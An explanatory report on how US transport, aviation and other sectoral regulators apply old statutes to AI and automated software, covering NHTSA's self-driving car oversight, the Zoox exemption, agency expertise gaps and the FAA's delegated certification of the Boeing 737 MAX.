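# How transport, banking, health and employment regulators without AI expertise have used their authority over AI

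## How agencies built for other purposes came to regulate AI

A sectoral regulator is a government agency with authority over one industry or activity, such as cars, banking or hiring, rather than over a technology. Most of the rules that bind AI systems today come from these agencies. Road safety agencies oversee software that steers cars, medical device agencies oversee software that reads scans, and employment regulators oversee software that ranks job applicants. Nobody planned this as a way to govern AI; the agencies, many of them decades old, already had their powers when the software came into use in their fields.

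Relying on existing agencies has since become deliberate policy in the United States. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advised Congress to create no new rulemaking body for AI and to work through "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise" and industry-led standards. A bipartisan House proposal followed in June. It would write existing federal programs into statute and allow federal law to override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The agencies' expertise is in subjects such as brakes, loans or X-rays, and whether they also knew anything about machine learning varies by agency.

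### How an old statute covers new software

A legislature cannot write technical rules for every industry it wants to regulate, so it passes a statute that sets a goal and gives an agency the power to work out the details. American lawyers call this an organic statute. *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that such a statute both grants the agency's authority and limits it.

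A statute can give an agency narrow or broad authority. In the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), Chief Justice John Roberts described the usual forms this takes. Some statutes authorize an agency to define a particular term. Others let it "fill up the details" of a scheme, or regulate within the limits of a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In one of the Court's examples, a statute requires a report of any defect in a nuclear facility that could create a substantial safety hazard, and leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define such a hazard by regulation.

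A legislature does not have to foresee a technology for these statutes to cover it, because they mostly describe things by their purpose or their effect on people. A car with no human driver is still a motor vehicle. Under American law, a product intended for diagnosing disease is a medical device whether it contains a lens or a neural network. Discrimination law governs how an employer chooses among applicants, even when the employer uses a program to choose.

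The same wording also keeps an agency out of other fields. Sharma and Rozenshtein give the example of the Federal Communications Commission, which might have authority over AI in telecommunications but would have none over AI in health care or finance. This arrangement suits general-purpose models badly because their makers sell them for no particular use. Several agencies may have authority over parts of what such a model does, while none has authority over the model itself.

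In 2024 the Supreme Court returned to judges the final say on how broadly an old statutory term applies. For the previous forty years, under a doctrine named after the 1984 case *Chevron*, a judge reviewing an agency's reading of the statute it administered first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the point. If it had, that settled the matter. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading the agency offered, even one the judge would not have reached alone. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, a dispute over a fisheries rule, and told judges to use their independent judgment to find the best reading. An agency's view can still persuade, depending on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is, and the Court thought it especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Earlier decisions that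 upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* still stand. Where the best reading is that Congress gave the agency discretion, the court decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

The damage to agencies is therefore uneven. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) notes that *Chevron* never governed agencies' policy choices, which judges still review leniently, and that it is unclear whether agencies will lose more cases. The report also says that agencies may read their statutes less expansively and that Congress may delegate power more explicitly. For AI, an agency with express power to define terms has lost little, while one that applies a decades-old word to a learning system in a new way faces more legal risk than it did before 2024. Agencies must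 also now persuade judges that their reading of a statute is correct, which is harder for those that know little about the technology.

### What an agency can do with its power

The strongest instrument is the binding rule, which has the force of law for every firm it covers. American agencies usually make one through "notice and comment", in which the agency publishes a proposal, anyone may comment, and the agency must respond before it issues the final text. Approvals and exemptions are narrower. An approval lets one product onto the market, and an exemption releases one firm from a rule that its product cannot meet. Under supervision, officials examine a firm continually and can demand changes, often in private, and much of their influence comes from the firm knowing that they will return.

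In guidance, an agency states what it expects or how it interprets the law. Guidance has no legal force of its own and the agency can withdraw it quickly, but firms tend to follow it because the agency that wrote it may later judge them. Enforcement after harm includes investigations, fines, recalls, settlements and lawsuits. An enforcement order binds the firm that receives it as tightly as any rule, but enforcement ranks low as a way of governing a technology because it comes late and serves only as an example to other firms. Silence, where an agency has power but does not use it, ranks lowest. Existing rules still apply, but firms have to guess how.

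Agencies have been instructed to prefer weak instruments, so their use of one is not necessarily a sign of ignorance. In November 2020, Russell Vought sent every federal agency a memorandum known as M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020). He was then director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' rules. Vought told agencies to consider new regulation only after deciding that it was necessary, and listed alternatives including guidance, waivers, pilot programs and voluntary standards. He also allowed for "not taking any action" where existing rules sufficed or the costs of a new rule would exceed its benefits. An agency that took no action on AI after that may have lacked the knowledge to do more, or may have been following these instructions.

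Agencies also differ in what they check and when. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the standards, and the agency checks afterwards. An American carmaker certifies its own new model and starts selling it, but the road safety agency can test cars bought from dealers and order a recall if they fail. Under premarket review, the agency must clear or approve the product before it is sold. A company with software that flags possible tumors on a scan, for example, normally has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before hospitals can buy it. Under supervision, the agency oversees the firm rather than approving each product. A bank does not need permission for each new credit-scoring model, but its examiners can ask for the documentation, question the people who built the model and tell the bank to fix it, usually in private.

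Each arrangement requires the agency to have technical knowledge at a different point. Under self-certification, the agency needs little at launch but a great deal after a crash, when it has to work out what the software did. A premarket reviewer must judge evidence that the applicant selected and prepared. A bank examiner must be able to argue with the bank's own modelers.

### Where the knowledge comes from

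An agency that lacks this knowledge can hire people who have it. Sharma and Rozenshtein note that the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, employs technologists and data scientists, but they add that agencies depend on Congress for their budgets and cannot match what technology companies pay. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, cite an estimate that in 2020 about 60 percent of new PhDs in machine learning went into industry, 24 percent into academia and less than 2 percent into government. Recruitment has not clearly improved since. Nextgov/FCW reported in May 2026 that Tech Force, a federal program that set out in 2025 to hire 1,000 technologists, had so far brought in 10.

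Agencies can also borrow from a standards body. A committee, usually with industry engineers in the majority, writes a technical document that lawyers call a consensus standard. The agency can then adopt the standard in a rule or accept compliance with it as evidence of safety. Since 1996, an American statute has required agencies to use such standards instead of government-specific ones unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Vought applied the same preference to AI and argued that officials who sit on the committees will gain expertise there. He also warned agencies not to let the practice entrench incumbents, which is a worry because the incumbents' engineers do much of the drafting.

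Agencies without AI expertise can instead rely on private laboratories, auditors or certifiers to do the testing and report the results. Vought asked agencies to consider private "conformity assessment", meaning checks that a product has the characteristics a standard requires, before proposing their own regulations or compliance programs. The agency then doesn't have to run the tests itself, but it still has to be able to tell good evaluators from bad ones. The firm being tested also often pays the evaluator, which gives the evaluator a reason to please it.

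An agency can also rely on the company it regulates, which runs the tests, submits the results and explains its design while officials ask questions. This option costs the agency the least, and every arrangement described above involves some of it. Even plans to build up government capacity include it. When the White House asked Congress to make sure that national security agencies could understand frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time, it named consultation with the models' developers as one of the means.

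All four courses face the problem economists call information asymmetry. The firm knows more about its product than the agency does, and has commercial reasons to withhold some of what it knows. Training data, code and internal test results are usually trade secrets. Agencies can use investigative powers to make firms disclose some of this material, but not every agency has the powers it would need. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), a chapter of a report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, quotes the policy researcher Alex Engler, who says many agencies lack, among other things, the authority to make firms retain data, code and models, the authority to subpoena that material, and the technical ability to audit the systems.

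AI can be harder to investigate than a car's brakes because the workings of an automated system may be unclear even to its developer, as federal enforcement agencies observed in a joint statement quoted by NTIA. An agency cannot use a subpoena to obtain information that nobody has recorded. An agency trying to acquire AI expertise also needs some of it already to choose the right specialist, standard or auditor, and to notice what a company's submission leaves out.

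Dependence of this sort can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because officials who hear about a technology only from the firms that sell it may come, in good faith, to see its risks as those firms do. The revolving door, the movement of staff between an agency and the firms it regulates, raises a similar suspicion, since an examiner who hopes for a job at a bank has a reason to go easy on it. But this movement can also inform a regulator. An engineer who leaves a carmaker for the road safety agency brings knowledge that the agency could hardly get otherwise.

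### When the White House asked agencies to list their powers

The federal government once tried to find out what authority over AI its agencies already had. An executive order of February 2019 required agencies with regulatory powers to review them and submit plans, and M-21-06 supplied the form. Vought asked each agency for:

- the statutes that authorized it to regulate AI
- the information about private-sector AI that it was already collecting
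- the AI uses within its authority that mattered most
- the existing rules that stood in the way of AI
- any regulatory action it was planning

Agencies had until May 17, 2021 to send in the plan, and had to post it on their websites.

Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford searched for the plans in October and November 2022, about a year and a half after the deadline. Of the 41 agencies they assessed, five had published one: the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services (HHS) and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the Agency for International Development. The Department of Transportation, which includes both the road safety agency and the aviation regulator, had not published a plan, and neither had the Departments of Commerce, Homeland Security, or Housing and Urban Development.

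The five replies varied widely. HHS, the FDA's parent department, identified 11 statutes that directly or indirectly let it regulate AI, more than 32 collections of information, 12 priority uses, 10 barriers and four planned actions. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section of the form. The accompanying web notice, the Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021), contains only a statement that the department had no information to give.

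Lawrence and colleagues attribute the poor response mainly to a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership. This is plausible, and the HHS reply supports it, since the department had already written an AI strategy and the FDA had an action plan for AI-based devices. But the count of five plans from 41 agencies is weaker evidence than it appears, because neither the order nor the memorandum named the agencies that had to reply. The researchers asked a member of the responsible White House committee, received no answer, and drew up the list of 41 themselves, so some of the 36 missing plans may never have been required. Timing probably mattered too, as the researchers acknowledge, because the memorandum came out about 16 months late, in the last weeks of a presidency, with a deadline that fell under the next one.

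The form's wording may also have produced some blank answers. Agencies had to list statutes that authorized regulation "specifically on the development and use of AI applications". Hardly any sectoral statute mentions AI, so an agency that took the question literally could truthfully answer "none" even if it had ample power over AI products in its field. HHS reached its total of 11 by including statutes that applied indirectly. The answers may therefore reflect how agencies understood the question at least as much as what they had the power to do.

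These counts describe the government just before the release of ChatGPT, and agencies have since gained and lost both staff and rules. There is still demand for the list that OMB wanted. PYMNTS reported that a group of lawmakers asked early in 2026 for a review of AI law that would include "existing laws and regulations that could be applied to AI". The Trump administration had meanwhile told agencies to review the AI regulations in their own fields, with the aim of eliminating or preempting them.

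## The US road safety agency and self-driving cars

The Department of Transportation was one of the departments with no published plan in late 2022, but its road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had power over AI. NHTSA regulates motor vehicles, with or without a human driver, under a sixty-year-old safety act. It has used the act to collect crash reports, investigate self-driving software, push companies into recalls and grant exemptions. It still has no binding rule on how well the software must drive.

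### Standards and recalls

NHTSA has two main jobs, as its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, explained in *National AV Safety Forum*, a March 2026 speech. It writes and enforces minimum standards for vehicles and their equipment, and over fifty years it has issued dozens of them, including standards for brakes, tires, headlights and windshields. It also polices defects, and can act on a fault in a car's design, construction or performance that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, even when no standard covers the technology.

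Carmakers certify their own cars, so NHTSA looks for faults once they are on sale, by testing cars, reviewing complaints and investigating crashes. In a recall, the maker must notify owners and fix the fault for free. Makers usually agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one. If the fault is in software, the fix may be a wireless update.

None of the standards covers driving skill. A company that adds self-driving software to an ordinary car, with a steering wheel and pedals, can certify it under the ordinary standards. It does not need NHTSA's permission to run the car without a driver, though some states require their own permits. The standards are an obstacle mainly for cars built without controls. Morrison gives the example of the braking standard, which measures how far a car travels after a set force is applied to a foot pedal, so a car with no pedal cannot take the test even if it brakes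 well.

NHTSA could write a standard for how self-driving cars drive, but the statute sets conditions. According to NHTSA's notice *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a standard must meet a need for motor vehicle safety, be practicable, and be stated in objective terms. The test procedure must also be objective and let the maker establish that its vehicle complies. Self-certification depends on this last condition because no official approves the car, so the maker must be able to run the test and get the same result as NHTSA would.

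### Why stopping for a school bus is hard to test

A braking test is easy to state objectively because speed, pedal force and stopping distance are all numbers. It is much harder to write an objective test for how a car should respond to a school bus that has stopped to let children off. Drivers must stop for the bus, but Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, came under scrutiny because its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026).

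NHTSA could park a school bus on a test track with its red lights flashing, send the car toward it at 30 miles an hour and require the car to stop at least 20 feet away. Any maker could run that test and get a clear result, but it would leave out many situations that occur on real streets. The bus may be half hidden by a truck, just over the crest of a hill, or on the far side of a median, where many states let traffic continue. Its lights may have changed from amber to red only a second earlier, or a child may still be crossing after the bus has folded in its stop sign. A maker could also tune its software to pass the published test without improving how the car drives in other situations.

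Testing more scenes helps, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five kinds of light, five road layouts, five positions for the bus and five for the child make 625. Passing once in each would prove little, because the software may respond differently to scenes that a person would find almost identical. To be 95 percent confident that a car fails less than once in 1,000 encounters of a given kind, a tester needs about 3,000 runs in a row without a failure.

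The tester could instead draw scenes at random from a large collection, which would make the test harder to game. But then a maker whose car was close to the limit could not be sure in advance that it would pass. Morrison told Bloomberg, in the interview carried by Transport Topics, that the maker should "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. A test realistic enough to be meaningful therefore tends to be less predictable for the maker.

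NHTSA would also have to choose a pass mark. One failure in 1,000 is arbitrary, and human drivers sometimes pass stopped school buses too. The agency could compare the software with the average driver or with a sober and attentive one, and the pass mark would depend on which it chose. It would also have to penalize needless stops, because otherwise a car that braked hard for every large yellow vehicle would pass. Morrison described the general problem as "how safe is safe enough?" and said that no government had yet written performance requirements objective enough for the American statute.

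### From voluntary guidance to compulsory crash reports

NHTSA's first lasting decision on self-driving cars was to issue voluntary guidance for developers, known as AV 2.0, in 2017. Morrison credits the document with giving companies, local governments and police a common baseline. The agency issued no other major guidance to developers for more than eight years, while robotaxis went from trials to a commercial service.

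For the first part of that period, NHTSA had no reliable way to learn of crashes and depended on news reports, police, or companies that chose to call. In 2021 it issued a Standing General Order requiring named companies to report crashes involving their automated systems by set deadlines. Because the order was an enforcement tool rather than a regulation, NHTSA could issue it without the long notice-and-comment process.

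The order relies on categories that industry wrote. SAE International, an engineering society formerly called the Society of Automotive Engineers, publishes a document named J3016 that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Connected Automated Driving's *Standardisation Bodies* describes how SAE has revised its definitions over time. In outline:

| Level | Who drives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The human, perhaps with warnings or momentary help |
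| 1 | The human, with help in either steering or speed |
| 2 | The software steers and controls speed, but the human must supervise throughout |
| 3 | The software, under limited conditions, with a human ready to take over when asked |
| 4 | The software, under limited conditions, with no need for a human to take over |
| 5 | The software, anywhere a person could drive |

NHTSA treats Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems and Level 2 as driver assistance. Borrowing the scale gave companies and officials a common vocabulary. Its weakness for a regulator is that a system's level depends on what the maker designed it to do, and no test measures that level. A company that describes its product as Level 2 makes the human driver responsible for supervising it, however much of the driving the software does.

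NHTSA amended the order in April 2025. Companies no longer had to file reports for months without a crash, and multiple companies no longer had to report the same crash. The agency also stopped requiring reports of some types of crash that had seldom led to follow-up. Condon (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Musk's DOGE is laying off workers at the auto safety agency*, that Tesla had criticized the reporting requirement and that watchdogs feared the new administration would abolish it. NHTSA kept the requirement and says that most crashes companies previously had to report are still reportable, and that it is drafting a rule to make the requirement permanent.

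From June 2025, when the amended order took effect, to the end of that year, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 driver assistance. These figures cannot be used to compare the two kinds of system on safety, because they do not account for miles driven and far more cars have driver assistance than drive themselves. NHTSA's follow-up with companies is better evidence that the order works. By July 2026, that follow-up had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. But the order covers only crashes, so it does not require companies to report a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

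### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA's largest use of its defect power over driving software concerned Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. The agency opened an investigation in 2021, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars for a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on whether the driver was paying attention. Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency* recounts that NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, having connected 14 deaths to drivers' misuse of Autopilot. NHTSA also opened a new inquiry into whether the update had been enough.

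Investigators argued that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, a question about human behavior, with which NHTSA has long experience. To obtain the recall, the agency did not need a standard for good driving or proof of what the neural networks had done wrong in each crash. The recall is a good example of what a regulator can achieve without deep knowledge of machine learning.

The case also shows that the method is slow. More than two years passed between the start of the investigation and the recall, while the cars stayed on the road. In 2024, NHTSA linked Autopilot to hundreds of crashes, at least 13 of them fatal, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Warns Trump Administration Gutting of NHTSA Puts Americans at Risk*. Because there was no agreed test of whether a system keeps its driver attentive, NHTSA had to judge the remedy largely by whether crashes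 continued.

NHTSA has also had to wait for driverless software to fail on public roads before it could respond. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 and suspended its freeway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. In July Morrison wrote to developers about vehicles that had obstructed firefighters and ambulances, and told them to fix the problem. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that by October NHTSA was reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. That month Walford also reported that a Tesla, said to be in its "Full Self-Driving" mode, had struck and killed a pedestrian on a California interstate.

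### Staff who could judge the software

NHTSA had a few people who understood self-driving systems. Its staff grew from about 600 to about 800 under President Biden, and the expansion included a team on automated vehicle safety. In February 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk led, extended its cuts to the agency. According to Planetizen's *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous* (2025) and Engadget, the Washington Post first reported on February 21 that 70 to 80 people were leaving the agency and that three of the roughly seven who worked on automated vehicles had been dismissed. One of the dismissed engineers said that very few people in the federal government had been able to understand the technology adequately, and "now it's almost nonexistent."

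Musk was also chief executive of Tesla, which NHTSA was investigating, and he had accused the agency of holding back self-driving technology. That does not prove that anyone aimed the cuts at the team. The government was dismissing recent hires across many agencies because they had less job protection, and the team had many of them because it was new. NHTSA told Condon that the reductions were "modest", that it had kept safety-critical positions, and that it was still considerably larger than four years earlier.

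Later figures are worse. At a Senate hearing in 2026, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees NHTSA, said that the agency had lost 25 percent of its employees and that its automation office had at one point been down to four people. She also said that NHTSA had opened 41 percent fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024. That figure covers every kind of vehicle defect, and a fall in one year can have several causes, but NHTSA relies on investigations and has few good substitutes for the staff who carry them out.

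NHTSA has some expertise relevant to AI in vehicles, but less in machine learning itself. From 2016 through 2025 its staff reviewed and exempted more than 460 imported self-driving vehicles for research and demonstrations, in over 360 projects. In a March 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA described research on simulation, on tests that mix real and virtual objects, and on recorders that would log a trip independently of the car's own sensors. With these recorders, the agency could one day stop relying on a company's account of what its car detected. According to the same report, the agency was still finishing "introductory research" into the AI techniques used in driving systems and how to validate them.

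### Old standards first, driving standards later

On March 10, 2026, Morrison announced that NHTSA had begun work on minimum performance standards for what he called the "competency" of automated driving systems. According to the department's July regulatory agenda, NHTSA would ask the public how to assess such systems, then identify "behavioral competencies" (things a car must be able to do in traffic) and objective, repeatable tests for each.

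Morrison has said that officials aim to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Lawyers at the firm Sidley Austin write in *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) that NHTSA has not even proposed a rule, and that it is "not at all clear" that this administration will complete the standards. An executive order also requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal whenever they propose a new one, although the other car rules now in progress might count toward the ten.

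Those other rules are moving faster. The agenda lists eight rulemakings to adapt ten existing standards to cars without human drivers. For example, NHTSA has proposed to exempt cars without manual controls from the windshield wiper standard, and to rewrite the braking standard so it no longer depends on a pedal. Such changes make sense, since nobody needs to see through the windshield to drive these cars. But they remove obstacles to these cars without testing the software that replaces the driver. NHTSA has meanwhile withdrawn AV STEP, a Biden-era proposal for a voluntary program in which companies would have opened their safety processes to review.

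### The Zoox exemption

On July 30, 2026, NHTSA announced a package of measures, the most concrete of which was permission for Zoox, an Amazon-owned company that builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Passengers sit facing each other, and the vehicle can drive in either direction. Zoox had at first certified on its own that the vehicle met every federal standard. NHTSA investigated that claim and closed the investigation in August 2025 by granting an exemption for demonstrations. Just Auto (2025) reported that Zoox had to remove or cover any statement that its vehicles met all the standards.

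The 2026 exemption goes further and allows commercial service. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, until July 31, 2028, without meeting parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, mirrors, brakes and sun visors. To grant the exemption, NHTSA had to conclude that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met every standard, and that the standards would otherwise keep it off the market.

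The agency can grant an exemption without an objective measure of safe driving because the law treats exemptions and standards differently. A standard must specify in advance what every maker has to do to pass. For an exemption, officials need only judge one application, after public comment, and may attach whatever terms they consider appropriate. Their judgment rests heavily on evidence that the applicant selected.

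NHTSA used its freedom over the terms of the exemption to require the robotaxi company Zoox to follow an "operational authorization". This sets out how Zoox's cars may operate, and NHTSA can change it as the software changes or safety problems appear. In the past, NHTSA rarely attached conditions to such exemptions, and any it did attach were fixed for the life of the vehicle. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, contrasts the new approach with a one-time decision on compliance. In effect, NHTSA has started to supervise Zoox much as an examiner supervises a bank.

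But NHTSA has this power over Zoox only because the car lacks the controls and mirrors that human drivers use. Software also drives Waymo's current cars, but they have those parts and so need no such approval, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. The power may also be temporary. NHTSA said in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that exemptions for individual vehicles "may no longer be necessary" once it has updated the old standards. If it finishes those updates before it has a driving standard, which now looks likely, companies will be able to sell cars without pedals while no federal conditions apply to how the cars drive. Companies would still have to report crashes and could still face recalls.

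The package also included smaller measures. NHTSA changed its rules so that an exemption can cover vehicles built before it was granted, published instructions for applicants, and asked for public comment on its updated safety guidance. It also announced a partnership to help write the driving standards.

### Who will help write the driving standard

NHTSA's partner is SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of the society that wrote the automation levels. It will run a three-year, $5 million consortium called A2SCEND to gather data and speed up work on the first performance standards. NHTSA did not name the members and said only that the consortium would bring together "experts". The omission is important because a consortium of university laboratories and crash investigators would probably choose different tests from one made up of robotaxi companies.

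The affiliate's earlier work running the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) gives some idea of what to expect. SAE, Ford, General Motors and Toyota founded AVSC in 2019, and its members make or operate the technology. Waymo and Uber joined early in 2023, and AVSC announced that November that Zoox and the truck developer Torc had joined. Torc listed the other members at that point as Aurora, GM and its subsidiary Cruise, Lyft, Motional and Volkswagen. The affiliate therefore already had a working relationship with companies that the new standard would bind, though this doesn't show that Zoox belongs to A2SCEND.

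AVSC's founders hoped to influence regulation from the start. A Ford executive said in AASHTO Journal's *SAE to Lead New Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium* that the goal was to speed up standards "that can lead to rule making". In 2021 AVSC published a best practice on how manufacturers should evaluate behavioral competencies, a concept NHTSA put at the center of its own plans five years later. Uhrinek (2024) reported in SAE's magazine that AVSC had also been asked for feedback on some of NHTSA's studies.

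There is a reasonable case for this. The companies have the driving data, and their engineers know which situations their systems find hard. NHTSA could not reproduce that knowledge with a handful of specialists. Companies also want a standard. USDOT's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Hosts First-Ever National AV Safety Forum* (2026) reports that Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, complained at the March 2026 forum about having to satisfy each state separately and hoped for a federal standard that applied everywhere. NHTSA says that A2SCEND will inform such a standard.

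The risk is that firms will favor tests their current systems already pass, and that the resulting federal standard will displace stricter state ones. The law firm Covington told clients in *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) that the next year and a half offered an "uncommon opportunity for industry to help shape vehicle safety rules". NHTSA could limit this risk by publishing A2SCEND's membership and data and by having outsiders check its tests. It has used outside testers before. In 2024 it gave DRI, an independent test consultancy, five contracts worth more than $5 million, partly to develop and validate test procedures for automated vehicles (Wood, *NHTSA grants contracts to DRI for vehicle safety research*, 2024).

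A three-year project that starts in the summer of 2026 ends in the summer of 2029, several months after Morrison wants the standards finished. NHTSA will have to either write the rule using partial results or leave it to the next administration.

### Gathering data before writing rules

NHTSA's strongest argument for waiting concerns the technology. The agency has found that fixed terms suit self-driving systems poorly, because a service may begin at low speed on a few streets and expand into something quite different. A standard written in 2017 might have tested for the wrong things or committed the industry to one company's design. The agency can still order recalls while it waits. Morrison also stresses that human drivers speed, drink and get distracted, so if the software turns out to be safer, rules that delay it will lead to more deaths.

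Cantwell agreed at the Senate hearing that the existing standards, designed for bumpers, doors and seat belts, do not fit the technology and that it needs a new approach. But she objected to "letting companies beta-test on our roads with no guardrails" while an understaffed agency works out what that approach should be. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told the same hearing that the companies are in effect asking the public to trust them. Smith thinks they should explain what they are doing and why they believe it is safe, and that capable, well-resourced officials should then question them.

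The critics have the stronger argument on staffing. Relying on recalls until the standards are ready makes sense only if NHTSA has enough people to find defects quickly, and the administration that chose this approach also cut the agency's staff. The data needed for the standards has also been slow to arrive. In 2019 the Transportation Department awarded $60 million for self-driving demonstrations, and Eno Center for Transportation's *USDOT Announces Recipients of $60M in ADS Grants* noted then that performance standards were needed and that two of the projects would gather data for them.

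Other governments have found a way to regulate self-driving cars without first solving the testing problem. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving systems and a matching global text for countries, such as the United States, that do not approve cars before sale. The regulation requires the maker to have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks during design and after launch. The maker must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for the conditions in which it will operate. The draft that NHTSA put out for comment in January also covered how the maker tests its cars and monitors them on the road.

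For the school bus, a company would have to argue that its car is safe rather than simply pass a single track test. It would have to explain how it identified the ways its car might meet a bus, show results from simulation and real roads, say what failure rate remains and why that is acceptable, and describe how it would detect and correct mistakes after launch. An assessor could reject the argument if it left out hills or children hidden from view. This approach is less consistent than a single test because two competent assessors may disagree about the same case, and the company cannot be certain of the outcome beforehand.

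The American statute rules out that uncertainty. The United States voted for the global text, along with China, Japan and European countries, but the vote does not bind American carmakers. NHTSA would first have to turn the text into a federal standard, and a requirement to "submit a convincing argument" is hard to state in objective terms. The agency has more freedom when it sets conditions for an exemption. Its updated guidance also covers safety management systems, but developers don't have to follow it. Even if a safety case were mandatory, officials would need to be able to find flaws in it, which takes more expertise than measuring a car's stopping distance.

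## The US aviation regulator, delegated certification and machine learning

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is in the same department as NHTSA but, unlike NHTSA, checks products before they are sold. An aircraft maker must first satisfy the FAA that its design is safe, and each finished aircraft then needs its own certificate before delivery. This premarket review is formally among the strictest for any product, but the manufacturer's employees do most of it on the FAA's behalf.

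### Company engineers who act for the government

Approving a design requires a "finding" on each of a long list of safety requirements, an official judgment that the evidence shows compliance. Federal law lets the FAA delegate these findings. Under its Organization Designation Authorization program, the agency authorizes a company to set up a unit of its own employees who make findings for the government. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as an independent group within the company that represents the agency. But Boeing pays the unit's members, and DOT OIG (2015), the Transportation Department's inspector general, explained that the company oversees the employees who do the delegated work, while the FAA oversees the company.

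The FAA justifies delegation mainly by its limited resources. According to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the agency's predecessor began appointing private individuals to do certification work in the 1940s and extended the practice to companies in the 1950s because the aircraft industry was growing faster than the agency could handle. The current program dates from 2005. In its guidance on the program, the FAA calls delegation "a privilege, not a right" and lists its own workload among the reasons for granting it.

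The FAA now delegates most aircraft certification work to manufacturers, who do more than 90 percent of it, according to an estimate by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in AVweb's *FAA Doesn’t Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*. Some FAA staff thought this had gone too far. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, three unions (PASS, NATCA and AFSCME) filed a formal dissent, *Aircraft Certification “Transformation” Pre-Decisional Involvement Report*. They objected to a plan to cut the share of certification resources spent on the FAA's direct involvement in critical steps from about 40 percent to 15 percent.

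The case for delegation rests on expertise as well as money. Boeing's engineers know a new Boeing better than any official can, and the FAA could not hire enough people of the same quality to repeat their work. The objection is that the company employs the people who judge its aircraft. Experiments in other fields have found that who pays auditors affects what they report.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX was an updated version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger and sat further forward than the old ones, which tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers. Boeing added a flight-control program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counteract this. When a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots.

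MCAS was conventional software, not AI. Engineers wrote its rules rather than training it on data. It is relevant here because it is the best-documented case in which a regulator left the evaluation of safety-critical software to the firm that made it, and the evaluation failed.

The aircraft had two of the sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On October 29, 2018, a false reading on Lion Air flight 610 led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff in very similar circumstances, killing 157 people.

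Boeing's engineers assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and the FAA let Boeing's delegated unit approve the assessment. Boeing rated such a failure in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic" on the industry's scale. A system with that rating could depend on a single sensor. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds.

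### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

The fullest public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after investigating for 18 months and obtaining about 600,000 pages of records. They found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not report this to the FAA.

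Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS sound unimportant. Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the older 737 to move to the MAX after a short computer course, without expensive simulator sessions. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In 2013, Boeing staff noted that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and training, and they planned to present it as an addition to an existing system.

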